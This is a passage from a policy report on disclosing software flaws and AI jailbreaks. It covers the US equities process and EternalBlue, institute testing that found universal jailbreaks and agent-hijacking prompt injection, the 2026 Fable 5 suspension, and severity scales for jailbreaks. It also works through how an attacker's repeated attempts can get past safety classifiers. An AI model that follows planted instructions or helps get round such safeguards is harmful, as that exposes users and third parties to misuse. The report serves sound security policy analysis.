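4. If they fail, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if it can't reach a consensus. Ten departments and agencies sit on the board, including the Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, the CIA and the Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs.
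5. An agency that disagrees with the result can take the dispute to more senior officials through the National Security Council.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that submitted the flaw tells the vendor, within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep it, the board reconsiders every year until the flaw is disclosed or becomes public some other way.

The default is to disclose a flaw "absent a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. The board first considers defence, including how widely people use the product, how likely attackers are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs this against how useful the flaw is for spying or law enforcement and whether another method would work. It also considers how companies and allied governments would react if they learned that the United States had known about the flaw. The charter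 gives these criteria no weights, so two boards could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions.

The charter exempts flaws covered by agreements with partners or involved in sensitive operations, and the details are classified. An agency reports these flaws only to the board's chair. In a similar case in 2016, the FBI paid an outside party to unlock the iPhone of one of the attackers in the San Bernardino mass shooting. The FBI then said it hadn't bought the rights to the technical details, so it had nothing it could submit for review. A company that sells exploits can therefore decide by contract whether the vendor learns of a flaw.

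Official figures are scarce. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, and that the other 9% included some that vendors had fixed before it told them. But a percentage gives equal weight to a minor flaw and one that gives access to most of the world's Windows machines. In early 2025, the government released its first official count under the charter, reporting 39 disclosures for fiscal year 2023. It had first considered ten of these flaws in earlier years, which suggests that the annual review does change some decisions. The count didn't include flaws that the government kept secret.

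Britain published a similar process in 2018. GCHQ runs it and starts from a presumption of disclosure. At least once a year, it reviews the flaws it has kept secret. A panel of specialists considers each flaw first and passes disputed ones to a more senior board. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre chairs the committee that handles the hardest cases. This gives an official responsible for cyber defence a strong say in those decisions, but the centre is part of GCHQ.

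### EternalBlue by date

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. It let an attacker take over a machine without its user doing anything. The *Washington Post* reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years, and that officials had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep secret.

| Date | What happened | Who could use the flaw |
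|---|---|---|
| For over five years | The NSA uses EternalBlue to collect intelligence | The NSA |
| August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers begin posting stolen NSA tools | The NSA and whoever held the stolen tools |
| Early 2017 | The NSA warns Microsoft | The same |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch | Also anyone able to work out the flaw from the patch |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | Anyone, against unpatched machines |
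| 12 May 2017 | The WannaCry worm begins to spread | Anyone, against unpatched machines |

WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment to unlock them. It disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. Six weeks later another worm, NotPetya, used the same exploit and did even more damage. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the White House published the charter for its equities process amid growing concern about attacks that used lost government tools.

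Users had 59 days to install the patch before WannaCry. If the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it, users would have had years, and more of the old machines would have been replaced before the attack. The warning still helped a lot, because without it the Shadow Brokers would probably have published a working exploit for a flaw with no patch. But the NSA seems to have given the warning because it had lost control of the exploit, which made the flaw much less valuable to the NSA and more dangerous to everyone else.

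The NSA's defenders can point out that WannaCry, like Code Red in 2001, mostly hit machines whose owners hadn't installed an available patch. Former officials also told the *Post* that EternalBlue had produced exceptionally good intelligence. Because that intelligence is secret, people outside government can't weigh it against the damage to hospitals, which makes it hard for them to check a process that depends on the comparison.

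Using an exploit can also reveal it to others. The security firm Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group, which others have linked to China, was using a version of an NSA tool in March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers had posted anything. Symantec thought the group might have built its version from traces of an NSA attack. The group combined that version with an exploit for a related flaw in the same part of Windows.

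### How long does a secret flaw stay secret?

Keeping a flaw secret is less dangerous if nobody else is likely to find it. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure the chance that someone else will, which Rescorla could not estimate well in 2004.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND examined about 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected over 14 years. They estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection in a year. The exploits and their underlying flaws lasted an average of 6.9 years after discovery. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and an encryption library. They concluded that 15% to 20% of flaws are discovered independently at least twice within a year.

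The difference matters more the longer a state keeps a flaw. If a flaw has the same chance $r$ of rediscovery each year, the chance that someone else finds it within $T$ years is

$$P = 1-(1-r)^T.$$

Over five years, roughly as long as the NSA used EternalBlue, the chance that someone else also finds a given flaw is 25% by RAND's estimate and between 56% and 67% by the estimate from Herr and colleagues.

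Neither figure quite measures what a government needs to know. RAND's 5.7% is too low because RAND could count a rediscovery only if it became public. It would have missed a foreign spy agency that found the same flaw and also kept it secret. Herr and colleagues studied products that many people were searching for flaws, often for money, and their data included flaws that were easy to find. A flaw that has escaped notice for a year is probably harder to find than average, so compounding their rate over five years exaggerates the risk.

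EternalBlue became public through theft, which neither estimate covers. If a flaw also has a yearly chance $s$ of being stolen or leaked, the chance of losing exclusive control becomes

$$P = 1-\bigl[(1-r)(1-s)\bigr]^T.$$

With RAND's rate and an invented 5% for $s$, the five-year risk rises from 25% to 42%. A thief is also likely to take many exploits at once, as the Shadow Brokers did, so a government can't reduce the danger of theft much by judging each flaw on its own.

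Both studies also predate AI models that can find software flaws. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) quotes a White House official on "vulnerability discovery at a scale" not seen before. If AI has raised the rate of rediscovery, a secret flaw loses its value sooner and is more dangerous to keep.

### What the AI institutes test

Governments also look for jailbreaks, but they mostly give this job to bodies outside their intelligence agencies. UK AISI is part of Britain's science and technology department, and CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department. Both test models' abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and how well safeguards prevent misuse. They have also worked on public contests such as Gray Swan's.

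Developers give the institutes access to unreleased models voluntarily. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. UK AISI has similar arrangements with developers. The companies have sometimes provided prototypes of their safeguards, models without some safeguards, and internal documentation. This lets the institutes find weaknesses that an outsider would take much longer to find, but a developer that disliked the results could end the arrangement.

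The details go to the developer first. In September 2025 OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT agent that July. Combined with a way of hijacking the agent, they could have let an attacker control the computer it was using and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI had also sent the company more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said the same month that one universal jailbreak from the institutes had led it to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that technique. Unlike the contest papers, the companies' accounts show government testing leading to fixes, though the companies chose what to publish.

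UK AISI also measures how long its experts take to break a model's safeguards. In December 2025 it compared two models released six months apart. Its experts found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in about ten minutes on the earlier model, but needed more than seven hours on the later one, roughly 40 times as long. UK AISI had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and UK AISI reported large differences between developers, so the comparison mainly shows that safeguards can become much harder to break within half a year.

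On 30 April 2026, UK AISI reported a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a finding covered in disclose.io's disclosure policy newsletter, *Policy Pulse* (2026). The jailbreak got harmful answers to every malicious cyber request that UK AISI tried, including in long agentic exchanges. It took six hours of expert work to develop. GPT-5.5 had also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. UK AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours for that attack, so the safeguards were restricting access to a significant capability.

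Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, which describes the model's tests, gives a similar result from June 2026. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, summarises it. UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer agent tasks, where a model can do more of an attacker's work. The extension took longer, but days is still a short time for a well-funded group.

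These times are much shorter than the estimated 1,736 hours that bounty participants spent on Anthropic's newest classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the bounty covered a different system and different dangerous questions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a few experienced specialists can find what a crowd misses. UK AISI has also published research on automated attacks that can make jailbreaks easier to find. CNAS believes that this research began a new era of easier jailbreaking, but its examples don't establish that. UK AISI's experts needed over seven hours to jailbreak one model before the research appeared, and six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5 on a different subject afterwards.

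An ordinary criminal would probably need longer than the six hours that the institutes' expert testers took, because the testers have practised on many models and don't have to worry about losing their accounts. But once somebody has developed a universal jailbreak, other people can use it without repeating the work.

### Who hears about a government's jailbreak

The public usually learns that a jailbreak exists and roughly how long it took to find, but not how it works. A jailbreak of GPT-5.5 also affects companies that build products on it, and *Policy Pulse* points out that existing disclosure programmes weren't designed for a flaw that reaches all those customers at once. It says precedent is now settling who gets advance notice, mostly without advice from people who run those programmes. UK AISI has at least helped write guidance on how developers should handle reports of bypasses.

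CAISI can download an open-weight model and test it without an agreement. In September 2025 it reported that the most secure model then available from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. In 2026 it tested a newer DeepSeek model on 285 hacking challenges and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability. Those results may be accurate, but a government has a reason to publicise weaknesses in a rival country's models and to discuss those in its own companies' models privately. Publishing the test methods in full would make the comparison easier to check.

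In June 2026, CNAS proposed that CAISI and the NSA set up a standing process for reported jailbreaks. They would reproduce each one, try variants against other developers' models, and judge its severity by four measures:

- how many kinds of request it works on
- whether it works only for single answers or also for long agent tasks
- how dangerous the resulting help is
- how many people could obtain or reproduce it

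The government would then match its response to the severity, from asking for a patch to having a model taken offline. The Commerce Department had just barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 after a reported jailbreak, without such a process.

Jailbreaks have no neutral triage service, and the proposal would create something like one. It would also put jailbreak reports in the hands of the NSA, which runs the secretariat for software flaws and exploits some of those flaws. CNAS wants the two bodies to authorise public disclosure "in a manner that minimizes security risk", but it doesn't say whether the NSA could keep a jailbreak for its own use.

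The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, already gives the NSA a role in testing. Under section 3, the NSA's director decides, based on classified tests, which models are powerful enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government such a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out turning this arrangement into a compulsory licence.

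### Would a state keep a jailbreak secret?

The equities charter doesn't mention jailbreaks, and no government is known to have published a policy on keeping them secret. What follows is therefore an inference from how hosted models work.

A jailbreak of a hosted model seems much less worth keeping secret than a zero-day. When the NSA used EternalBlue, the attack took place on the target's computers, where Microsoft couldn't see it. Someone who uses a jailbreak sends every request to the developer's servers, so the developer may notice and can then retrain a classifier within days without announcing it. Even if nobody notices, the developer may replace the model within a year, whereas the exploits in RAND's collection lasted almost seven years on average.

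A state can also get unrestricted help from AI without a jailbreak, by asking a developer at home for a version with fewer safeguards or by downloading an open-weight model and training it to stop refusing. A secret jailbreak would be most useful to a state whose own models were far behind. But that state would have to send its questions about weapons or targets to a foreign company, which might pass them to its own government.

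Open-weight models are an exception to the argument about durability, because a jailbreak keeps working on copies that people have already downloaded. A state wouldn't need a jailbreak for its own copy, because it can remove the safeguards by retraining, but it might want one to use against a service that someone else runs on the same model.

A state has more reason to keep a prompt injection flaw secret than an ordinary jailbreak. Planted text could make a foreign official's AI assistant forward documents, much as spyware would. A developer that hosts the assistant could still see the traffic, but it could easily miss one planted message among millions. A prompt injection flaw would also fit the equities process quite well, because it gives an attacker access to someone else's information. An ordinary jailbreak fits less well, since it gives the user forbidden answers without breaking into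 anyone's system.

A government could also withhold a jailbreak it doesn't want to use. If a technique works on both American and Chinese models, CAISI might tell only the American developers. The Chinese models would then remain easy to misuse, including against Americans.

### The 2026 clearinghouse

The equities process handles flaws that the government finds, while Section 2(d) of the June 2026 order deals mainly with the growing number of flaws that AI helps everyone find. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", in consultation with the NSA, the national cyber director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The clearinghouse is meant to prevent duplicate scanning, find and confirm flaws, prioritise repairs and distribute patches. Companies take part voluntarily, and the order assigns the clearinghouse software vulnerabilities,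 not jailbreaks.

The administration launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle was already receiving reports, but gave no figures and, according to Gold, declined to name the companies involved. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) explains that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and doesn't direct companies to fix flaws.

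Reports to Gold Eagle go through VINCE, an online platform that CERT/CC already used to connect finders with vendors. Anyone can submit a report, anonymously if they prefer, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. Gold Eagle checks the reports and removes duplicates, and reports that meet the usual requirements become cases in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. The cases then follow the ordinary coordinated disclosure process. Finders can still go straight to the vendor, and probably most will.

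Experts gave the project a mixed reception in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Katie Moussouris said that a service that confirms reports before they reach maintainers, and routes the fixes to everyone affected, would be valuable. But she thought CERT/CC had too few analysts for the work, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at security firm Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in and wanted the government to rebuild CISA instead. Experts also criticised the choice of the Treasury to lead the project. Moussouris pointed out that researchers and vendors have built trust with CERT/CC over decades and have no such history with the Treasury. Support was strongest for telling people about patches and which to install first.

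Collecting unpatched flaws in one place also recreates part of the danger that EternalBlue exposed. Moussouris warned that a single break-in could give an attacker the flaws in many projects. The clearinghouse also involves agencies that do their own hacking. The NSA helped to shape it, and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) helps to manage it. Section 2(d) doesn't specify whether either may use a reported flaw before the vendor patches it, and the order never mentions the equities process. Researchers would have more reason to trust the clearinghouse if a rule barred anyone from exploiting flaws submitted for repair.

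Gold Eagle was still getting started in early September, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The firm advised companies to check their legal protection before taking part, because the 2015 law that shields them when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it. According to The Record, the same law makes Gold Eagle possible.

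Its place in the government's plans has since become less clear. In October, Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) reported that CISA had no visible role in the government's latest AI security project. In late November, the White House said it was reorganising how it handles cyber policy and operations after a change of leadership, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026). Moussouris had asked in August for a baseline for judging the clearinghouse. The most useful baseline would be how long flaws took to fix before the clearinghouse opened, because the number of incoming reports would rise with the use of AI even if the clearinghouse did not speed up repairs.

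## The Fable 5 suspension: a jailbreak report that took a model offline

In June 2026 the US government put more pressure on an AI developer over a jailbreak than any outside researcher could. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, a Commerce Department order led the company to switch it off for everyone for 18 days. The government and Anthropic still disagree about whether the jailbreak behind the order exposed dangerous hacking abilities or only routine work that weaker models could also do.

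### From Amazon's test to the order

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too good at hacking for general release. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations for defensive work, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and released Fable 5 to everyone else with much stronger safeguards.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
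| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | By Anthropic's account, officials give it 90 minutes to withdraw both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The export-control order arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic switches both models off |
| 14 June | Anthropic's technical staff are in Washington for talks |
| 16 June | The talks end without an agreement |
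| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 is available again worldwide |

Amazon researchers found the jailbreak while testing Fable 5 shortly after its release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call scheduled to discuss something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those made by Anthropic's competitors.

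Other reports suggest the warning was less accidental. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says that Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026) describes Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon hasn't confirmed any of this. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose money from the order.

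The two sides also disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat.

The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting every minute or so. His post *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records the first error at 9:59 p.m.

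### Two accounts of how serious it was

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a highly credible partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order when Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic patched the jailbreak. IAPP, citing Politico, reports that officials felt they had "proof" that Amazon's findings raised national security concerns, but the order gave no details.

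Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that evening, gives almost the opposite account. It describes a narrow technique that had revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. In a fuller account on 30 June, the company added that Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate how one of the flaws could be exploited. It said that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that all eight of the other models it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

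The best independent evidence comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and appears to be the only outside expert who has read Amazon's paper. She says in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code with deliberately planted ones. She considers the successful requests ordinary defensive ones, and told Axios that the government's response was far out of line with the paper. Anthropic chose her and gave her the paper, but she says it isn't paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026). She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

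Moussouris stressed to the Washington Examiner that the paper discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026). That offers limited reassurance, because researchers often use known flaws to check a model's answers. If the flaws tested were easy to find, strong and weak models would all find them, so Anthropic's comparison can't show whether the same technique would have worked on harder ones. Testing that would have required trying it on flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it hasn't described such a test.

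Several important claims have only one source.

| Claim | Who makes it | Outside support |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models could do the same | Anthropic | Moussouris broadly agrees, but no public retest |
| The repaired safeguards block the technique over 99% of the time | Anthropic | None public |
| CAISI considers the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic | None public |
| A group linked to China had already used the jailbreak | Unnamed sources, through Semafor | None public |

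CAISI's reported view calls for particular caution because accounts of it differ. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* states that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic claims only that CAISI tested both sets of safeguards and agreed that they were strong. If Anthropic has reported CAISI's view accurately, the Commerce Department's own testers considered the safeguards strong, even though the department had treated them as inadequate in its order.

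Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) says flatly that users got past the restriction on cyberattacks within days. Anthropic doesn't dispute that something got past its classifiers. The disagreement is about whether the classifiers needed to stop it.

### The safety margin

Anthropic sorts requests about cybersecurity into four groups. It prohibits some outright, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks "high-risk dual use", which includes writing exploits, because it can't yet tell professional testers from criminals. It allows many "low-risk dual use" requests but still blocks a large fraction. The fourth group is benign requests, such as ordinary programming and debugging, which the classifiers should let through.

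Searches for vulnerabilities fall into two of these groups. Anthropic wants to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't find, and to allow searches for flaws that are easier to find. A classifier can hardly determine from a request which kind of flaw the code contains, so it has to block some searches that turn out to be harmless.

A made-up scoring system shows how the safety margin works. Suppose the classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and blocks any that score above a threshold $c$. Truly harmful requests score at least 70, but a jailbreak disguises a request and lowers its score by $d$. The disguise gets a harmful request through only if

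$$70-d \le c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad d \ge 70-c.$$

With $c$ at 65, a disguise that lowers a request's score by five points is enough to get some truly harmful requests through. With $c$ at 40, the disguise must lower the score by 30 points. One that lowers it by 20 unblocks only requests that would otherwise score between 40 and 60, none of which are truly harmful. Anthropic says this is all Amazon's technique did. But the lower threshold also blocks undisguised requests that score between 40 and 65, many of them from people fixing their own software.

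Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before launch. It can also shrink a margin later. In a separate update, Anthropic says its classifier now blocks far fewer harmless biology requests than it did at launch.

### A fix that sends requests to a weaker model

Anthropic trained a classifier in response to Amazon's report. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws, so if the company is right about the severity, the fix barely changes what an attacker can get from its products. The fix matters more if the government was right to fear that the technique could draw on abilities that only the Mythos model has.

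Moussouris had warned that nobody could stop this behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests but hasn't said how many more, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the fix did more good than harm.

The fix also illustrates a problem with very strong pressure. In the deadline model, vendors are slow to fix flaws because $\lambda$, their share of the harm, is usually below 1. The order left Anthropic without its best public model for 18 days. If the jailbreak was as minor as the company says, Anthropic's loss was far greater than the harm to anybody else, so $\lambda$ was effectively well above 1. A developer in that position has reason to make its model refuse more harmless requests than is good for its users, to get the product back online.

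### What the last one per cent is worth

If the new classifier blocks 99% of attempts, the low end of "over 99%", and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through at least once in 69 attempts and a 95% chance in about 300. The classifier alone would therefore not stop an automated attack for long.

Anthropic replies that the leaks aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. If $q$ is the share of leaks that would help, each attempt has a $0.01q$ chance of producing a useful answer. When $q$ is zero, extra attempts achieve nothing. If one leak in twenty were useful, an attacker would need about 1,400 attempts for an even chance of getting a useful answer. Anthropic doesn't report how many leaks it examined, so $q$ could be small without being zero.

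Monitoring also helps. If it catches 1% of failed attempts and closes the account, as assumed earlier, an attacker with a 1% success rate has about a 50% chance of getting through before losing the account. If only one leak in twenty is useful, the chance of getting a useful one falls to about 5%. But monitoring may catch fewer than 1% of failed attempts here, because these requests resemble those of an ordinary programmer fixing bugs. Anthropic does keep Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks.

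These figures might also understate an attacker's chances of success. A classifier that misses a particular wording once may miss it nearly every time, so an attacker who finds that wording could keep using it. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, not variants of it.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and the government had no common way to rate what Amazon had found. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one before.

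The rating comes from four scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or attack tasks it works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

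The scorer starts with capability gain. If that is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the other scores don't matter. Otherwise the sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. People may never lower this level, but they may raise it, for instance if the developer has no quick fix or the jailbreak has revealed a serious unknown flaw in widely used software.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component widely used in Java programs. If a jailbroken model had found it in December 2021, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because the attacker would have had a way into a vast number of undefended systems. The scorer could raise the level for that flaw alone, even if the technique had found nothing else.

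If a jailbroken model found Log4Shell in the same code today, its output would be the same, but any scanner can now detect the flaw, so the jailbreak would add no capability and would rate CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that removes the safeguards for many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, and a database attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

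By this standard, Amazon's finding would probably rate CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right. Anthropic was a party to the dispute and wrote a scale that would have decided it in Anthropic's favour, though that doesn't make the scale wrong. The scale does replace an unhelpful argument about what counts as a jailbreak. When another researcher claimed one in June, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to give meaningful help with high-risk activities. Under the scale, a technique that gives no such help can still count as a jailbreak, with a rating of zero.

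Measuring severity against other tools also means that a jailbreak becomes less severe whenever a competitor releases a capable model with weak safeguards. That is reasonable for deciding which report to handle first, because blocking help that everyone can get elsewhere achieves little. But it is a poor guide to whether the industry as a whole is safe, because every developer could excuse its own jailbreaks by pointing to the others' models.

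### Comparison with CVSS and the CNAS proposal

CVSS rates software flaws from 0 to 10, mainly by how hard they are to exploit and how much damage they allow. Log4Shell scored 10 in 2021 and still does, because the score describes the flaw itself. CJS describes the extra help a model gives an attacker, which changes over time. CNAS, the Washington think tank, proposed its own four measures a few days before Anthropic outlined its scale.

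| | CVSS | CJS | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Damage to the affected system | Capability gain | "Unlocks": how dangerous the help is |
| Range of uses | No separate score | Breadth | Universality, including across subjects |
| Long agent tasks | Not applicable | No separate score | Depth |
| Effort to use it | Complexity, access needed | Ease of weaponization | Partly under diffusion |
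| Who can get it | Optional adjustment | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Result | 0 to 10 | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | A judgement, with no formula |

The most useful addition from CNAS is depth, which covers whether a jailbreak also works for long agent tasks. CJS could capture this under capability gain or ease of weaponization, but scorers might overlook it. CNAS also covers subjects other than hacking. But its four measures don't combine into a rating, so two officials could agree on all of them and still disagree about what to do.

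Both proposals leave out how many developers' models a technique works on. An older scoring system from the bounty company 0DIN starts with that number, which 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* calls the "blast radius." A tactic that breaks ten models scores higher than one that breaks a single model. In the contests, techniques that beat the most robust model often worked on others too, so knowing the blast radius would help decide whom to warn.

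Resilient Cyber raises two other objections. First, the scale doesn't account for where people use the model. Jailbreaking a customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than using the same technique on an agent that can change a company's live systems. CVSS has a similar weakness, and most organisations never adjusted its scores for their own circumstances. Second, the companies that own the scale also make the products being rated. Resilient Cyber would rather merge the scale with AIVSS, a broader scoring system for AI flaws from the security non-profit OWASP. Resilient Cyber's author helped found AIVSS and admits to being biased, though Anthropic is also represented among the founding members.

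The scale seems to have made little progress since July. In late November Anthropic still called it an early draft on its page, and no other developer appears to have published ratings that use it. The partners may be using it privately, but that doesn't help outsiders compare jailbreaks.

### An open channel for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme where security researchers can report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Outsiders can use it without first being chosen as testers, which Anthropic's older bounty required.

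Anthropic promised that a team would watch its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, it will start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It will also tell the government about significant jailbreaks and give officials new safeguards to test.

For less severe reports, the announcement sets no deadline for a fix and no date after which finders may publish. Anthropic also decides how severe a report is, so it controls whether its promise applies. The channel mainly helps researchers who have no direct contacts at Anthropic. It wouldn't have changed much in June, because Amazon had already reached Anthropic directly.

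### Embargo, severity scale or neutral coordinator?

An embargo would have given Anthropic more time. Project Zero gives vendors seven days to fix a flaw that attackers are already using, whereas Anthropic says it got 90 minutes. But few people would say an embargo should stop a company from warning its government about a national security risk. Secrecy also doesn't seem to have been the main concern, because Anthropic publicly outlined the technique on the evening of the order, before it had a fix. A vendor worried about attackers would be unlikely to do that.

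An agreed severity scale would have made the argument more precise, but it wouldn't have settled it. With CJS, the first question would have been whether weaker models could produce the same results, which is testable. The two sides could still have reached different ratings, because they judged the weaker models differently. Officials told Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because they hadn't reached the level of Mythos, while Anthropic relied on what those models could do with Amazon's examples.

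The lack of a neutral coordinator therefore seems to have mattered most. A coordinator trusted by both sides could have rerun Amazon's examples on Fable 5 and on weaker models, then tried the technique on harder flaws. Moussouris did part of this by reading the paper, but she had no authority and only one side had asked her. CAISI had the necessary skills, and by Anthropic's account it tested the safeguards. But it belongs to the department that issued the order, and its reported verdict became public only when the dispute was over.

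Even a good coordinator might not have prevented the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic after it extended access to an earlier Mythos model to about 50 more organisations, including a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of ties to China. If officials already wanted to restrict the model, they could still have issued the order after a finding that the jailbreak was minor, though it would have been harder to defend.

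## Where to report a jailbreak: FLARE-AI and the attempt to build common channels

Amazon's researchers could report the Fable 5 jailbreak directly to Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive could tell the Treasury Secretary about it. Most people who find a jailbreak don't know anyone at the company that made the model, so they depend on whatever reporting channel the company publishes. Many AI companies don't publish one.

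### What 264 AI companies accept

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies, chosen from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, because many companies that advertise AI barely use it. The study searched bounty platforms, the web and each company's own site for a way to report flaws, and found none for 96 companies (36%). Another 40% ran a bounty, 16% had a formal process for reports but didn't pay for them, and the remaining 8% gave only an email address or a similar contact.

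Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Companies that make models did better than the rest: 48% mentioned AI flaws, and only 8% had no reporting channel. Data science platforms did worst, with 68% having no channel, though their products are often harder for attackers to reach than a public chatbot.

The researchers then recorded which kinds of AI flaw the policies explicitly accept or exclude. The table shows six of them.

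| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements ("hallucinations") | 1 | 6 |

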